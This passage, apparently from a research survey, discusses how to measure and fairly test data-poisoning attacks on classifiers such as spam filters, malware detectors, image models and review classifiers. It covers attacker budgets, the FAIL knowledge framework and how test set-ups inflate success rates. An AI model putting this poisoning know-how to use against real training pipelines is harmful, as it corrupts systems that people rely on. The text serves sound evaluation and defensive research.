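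Suciu, Mărginean and colleagues (2018), in *When Does Machine Learning FAIL?*, divide performance after the attack by performance before it. If accuracy falls from 99% to 97%, this ratio is 0.98, which makes the drop look trivial even though the number of mistakes has tripled. The ratio suits their purpose of checking that a targeted attack does little damage elsewhere.

A study also needs a baseline, and the simplest is the same number of random label flips. In the ALFA experiment on artificial data described earlier, random flips hardly raised the error, so nearly all the damage came from the choice of which labels to flip. If random flips had done almost as much damage, the experiment would have shown mainly that the classifier couldn't tolerate noise. Suya and colleagues instead call an attack effective if it adds more error than the poisoning rate. By that rule, an attack on MNIST 1–7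 that adds 2.4 percentage points of error with 3% poison is ineffective.

### How to measure the attacker's budget

Most studies express the budget as a share of the training examples, which can hide what the attacker has to supply. The dictionary attack on SpamBayes added few messages but most of the training tokens. Suppose the review company has 10,000 honest reviews of 25 words each, all from different accounts. Two attackers each post 300 reviews:

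| Attacker's contribution, relative to the honest data | 25-word reviews, one per account | 500-word reviews, ten per account |
|---|---|---|
| Reviews | 3% | 3% |
| Words | 3% | 60% |
| Accounts | 3% | 0.3% |

A limit on review length or a limit of one review per account would hamper only the second attacker. If accounts cost a dollar each, the first attacker would pay $300 for them and the second $30. Writing the text also costs money, as in the earlier estimate for rewriting spam with GPT-4o, and the attacker pays even for texts that never reach training. If moderators reject half, he has to submit 600 texts to get 300 accepted.

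In some systems the attacker can't add training examples. Suciu and colleagues studied a system that predicts from tweets and public databases which software vulnerabilities criminals will exploit. Each training example is a known vulnerability, so an attacker can only post tweets that change the features of existing examples. The attacker's main resource is a network of established Twitter accounts, and the percentage of poisoned examples would be a poor measure of what that network costs.

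An attack's success at a given poisoning percentage also doesn't reliably predict its success at the same percentage on a dataset of a different size. Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues (2020), in *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?*, kept the poisoned share of an image dataset at 1% while varying the dataset's size. The attacks' success showed no consistent trend as the size changed, and which of two attacks worked better depended on the size. A study should therefore report both the number and the percentage of poisoned examples.

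### What the attacker knows and controls

Descriptions such as "black-box attack" don't specify what is hidden from the attacker. The FAIL framework of Suciu and colleagues divides his position into four parts:

- **Features:** which of the victim's features he knows, such as the vocabulary and the word weighting.
- **Algorithm:** what he knows about the learning method and its settings.
- **Instances:** which training examples he has.
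- **Leverage:** which features he can change.

Leverage is separate from knowledge. A reviewer may know that a company uses purchase dates as a feature but be unable to alter them.

Suciu and colleagues tested the framework with a targeted clean-label attack on an Android malware detector, a linear SVM with 545,333 features. The attacker wants the detector to miss one malicious app. He takes harmless apps, adds a few features of the malicious one, and relies on the victim to label them harmless. He also trains his own copy of the detector to check whether the attack works. The table compares the attack's success on his copy and on the real detector.

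| The attacker's limitation | Success on his own copy | Success on the real detector |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 50% |
| Knows 60% of the features | 77% | 12% |
| Knows 20% of the features | 79% | 3% |
| Uses a different training algorithm | 42% | 33% |
| Has only a tenth of the training apps | 69% | 27% |
| Has about half as many apps, from the same source but not in the training set | 36% | 29% |
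| Can change about 40% of the features | 32% | 32% |

Hiding features from the attacker did the most to protect the detector, and it also led him to overestimate his success. The attack worked 79% of the time on his copy of the detector but only 3% of the time on the real one, so a study that reported only the first figure would have greatly overstated the threat. Hiding features helped much less with an image classifier. The attack worked 63% of the time when the attacker couldn't see 39% of each image, compared with 70% when he knew everything.

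These figures are for attacks on single targets. An attack on overall accuracy may depend less on exact knowledge. In the feature-selection experiments on PDF malware, for example, a substitute dataset worked almost as well as the real one.

The system that uses tweets was strongly protected because attackers could change only some of its features. Its 72 features include counts of particular words in the tweets, but also severity scores and other database entries that a Twitter user can't edit. Even with full knowledge, attackers succeeded only 6% of the time. A review classifier could similarly use features that reviewers don't write, such as whether the customer later asked for a refund, but none of the studies described here tested this defence.

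### How test conditions change the result

Schwarzschild and colleagues repeated four published attacks on image classifiers, two targeted and two backdoor, and then changed one condition at a time. Under conditions close to those of the original papers, the attacks succeeded between 69% and 92% of the time. Several ordinary changes reduced this sharply:

- When the victim used common training practices such as randomly flipping and cropping the images, the success of the two targeted attacks fell from 92% to 51% and from 88% to 19%.
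- When the victim used ResNet-18, a more widely used network than in the original test, one backdoor attack fell from 69% to 18%.
- When the attacker didn't know the victim's network, three of the four attacks worked less than 20% of the time.
- When the target image was a mirror image of the one the attacker had prepared for, one targeted attack worked 7% of the time.

The original papers also ran few trials, between 10 and 50 in three cases, and some tested only one pair of classes, such as frogs and planes. Some "clean-label" images were so distorted that a person would have noticed. The tests of fine-tuning used the same images for pretraining and fine-tuning, which a company downloading someone else's model wouldn't do.

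Because the attacks had been designed for the original conditions, an attacker who expected the new ones might still succeed, but these results do show that success rates depend on the set-up. For example, gradient matching, a targeted attack also known as Witches' Brew, succeeded 26% of the time in Schwarzschild and colleagues' standard test and 79% of the time in Xu and colleagues' attacks on plane images. Both tests used the same image collection and poisoned 1% of it, but in the standard test the attacker didn't know two of the three victim networks, and the targets came from all classes.

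Text pipelines have many settings that can affect whether an attack works. An attack designed for raw word counts might fail after TF-IDF weighting, and one that relies on invented words might fail if the pipeline drops rare words.

### A fair test of a text pipeline

These problems suggest how to test an availability attack on a whole pipeline:

1. **Poison the raw text.** The attacker submits reviews or emails, and the pipeline cleans and labels them as it would any others. The study reports how many texts he submitted, how many reached training and which labels they received.
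2. **Change one step at a time.** Starting from a standard pipeline, the researchers switch off deduplication, then restore it and switch off stop-word removal, and so on. They run each version once with the original attack and once with an attack redesigned for that version.
3. **Let the attacker guess wrongly.** One attacker knows the pipeline. Another has the wrong vocabulary, the wrong learning method and substitute data from the same source.
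4. **Keep three sets of clean data apart.** The attacker uses one to design the attack, the company uses another to choose its settings, and nobody uses the third until the final measurement.
5. **Repeat the test.** The researchers use several datasets, with both high and low separability, and several random seeds.
6. **Include two defences.** The attacker knows one of them and tries to evade it, but doesn't know about the other.
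7. **Compare the attack with simpler changes.** One comparison adds the same number of honest texts, and another adds the same number of texts with random labels.

An attacker who can see the test set can tailor his poisoned examples to it. At 3% poisoning, attacks on the Dogfish image dataset raised the error to 31.8% on the test images but only to 6.5% on the clean training images. Suya and colleagues attribute the gap to two factors: the attacker could see the test set, which was small, and had many features to exploit. The test error alone would have greatly overstated the damage on new photographs.

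Repeating experiments guards against reading too much into small differences. Khan and Abusager found that randomly flipping 10% of the labels reduced a linear SVM's accuracy on clothing images by 6.6 percentage points, but flipping 20% reduced it by only 6.0 points. They used one random seed and 2,000 test images, which gives a standard error of one percentage point at about 70% accuracy, so the smaller loss at 20% probably doesn't mean that more poison does less harm. Suya and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, a larger poisoning budget never reduces the damage from the best attack. A clear fall in damage therefore suggests that the attack isn't the best one or that the measurement is noisy.

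A complete test is large but feasible for linear classifiers. It takes 3,360 training runs to cover four datasets, seven versions of the pipeline, four kinds of added data (honest texts, texts with random labels, and data from each of the two attackers), three levels of defence and ten seeds, not counting the work of designing the attacks. Researchers testing fine-tuned language models would probably have to use fewer pipeline versions or seeds.

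Published studies meet different parts of this standard:

| Study | Form of the poison | Steps varied separately | Attacker with wrong or missing knowledge | Datasets | Defences |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nelson and colleagues | Whole emails | Size and spam share of the training set | Yes | One email collection | Two, which the attack did not try to evade |
| Koh and colleagues | Word counts | Training method and sanitisation rule | Yes, about the training method | Two text datasets | Five, which the attacks were built to evade |
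| Suciu and colleagues | Tweets, apps, images and network data | The four parts of FAIL, for apps and images | Yes, for apps and images | Four, one partly text | Three, which the attack was built to evade |
| Schwarzschild and colleagues | Images | Yes | Yes | Two image datasets | None |
| Suya and colleagues | Feature vectors | Sanitisation and feature extraction | No | Eight, three of them text | Two rules applied together |
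| Shafee and colleagues | Tweets based on already cleaned text | No | Yes | One tweet collection | Human review only |

Newell and colleagues come closest to meeting the first condition because their attacks passed through cleaning, labelling and feature extraction on three datasets. None of the studies in the table combines raw text, separate changes to each cleaning step and both kinds of defence. Koh and colleagues have published their code and data, which researchers could use to generate word counts. They could then turn the counts into readable reviews and submit those to a complete pipeline.
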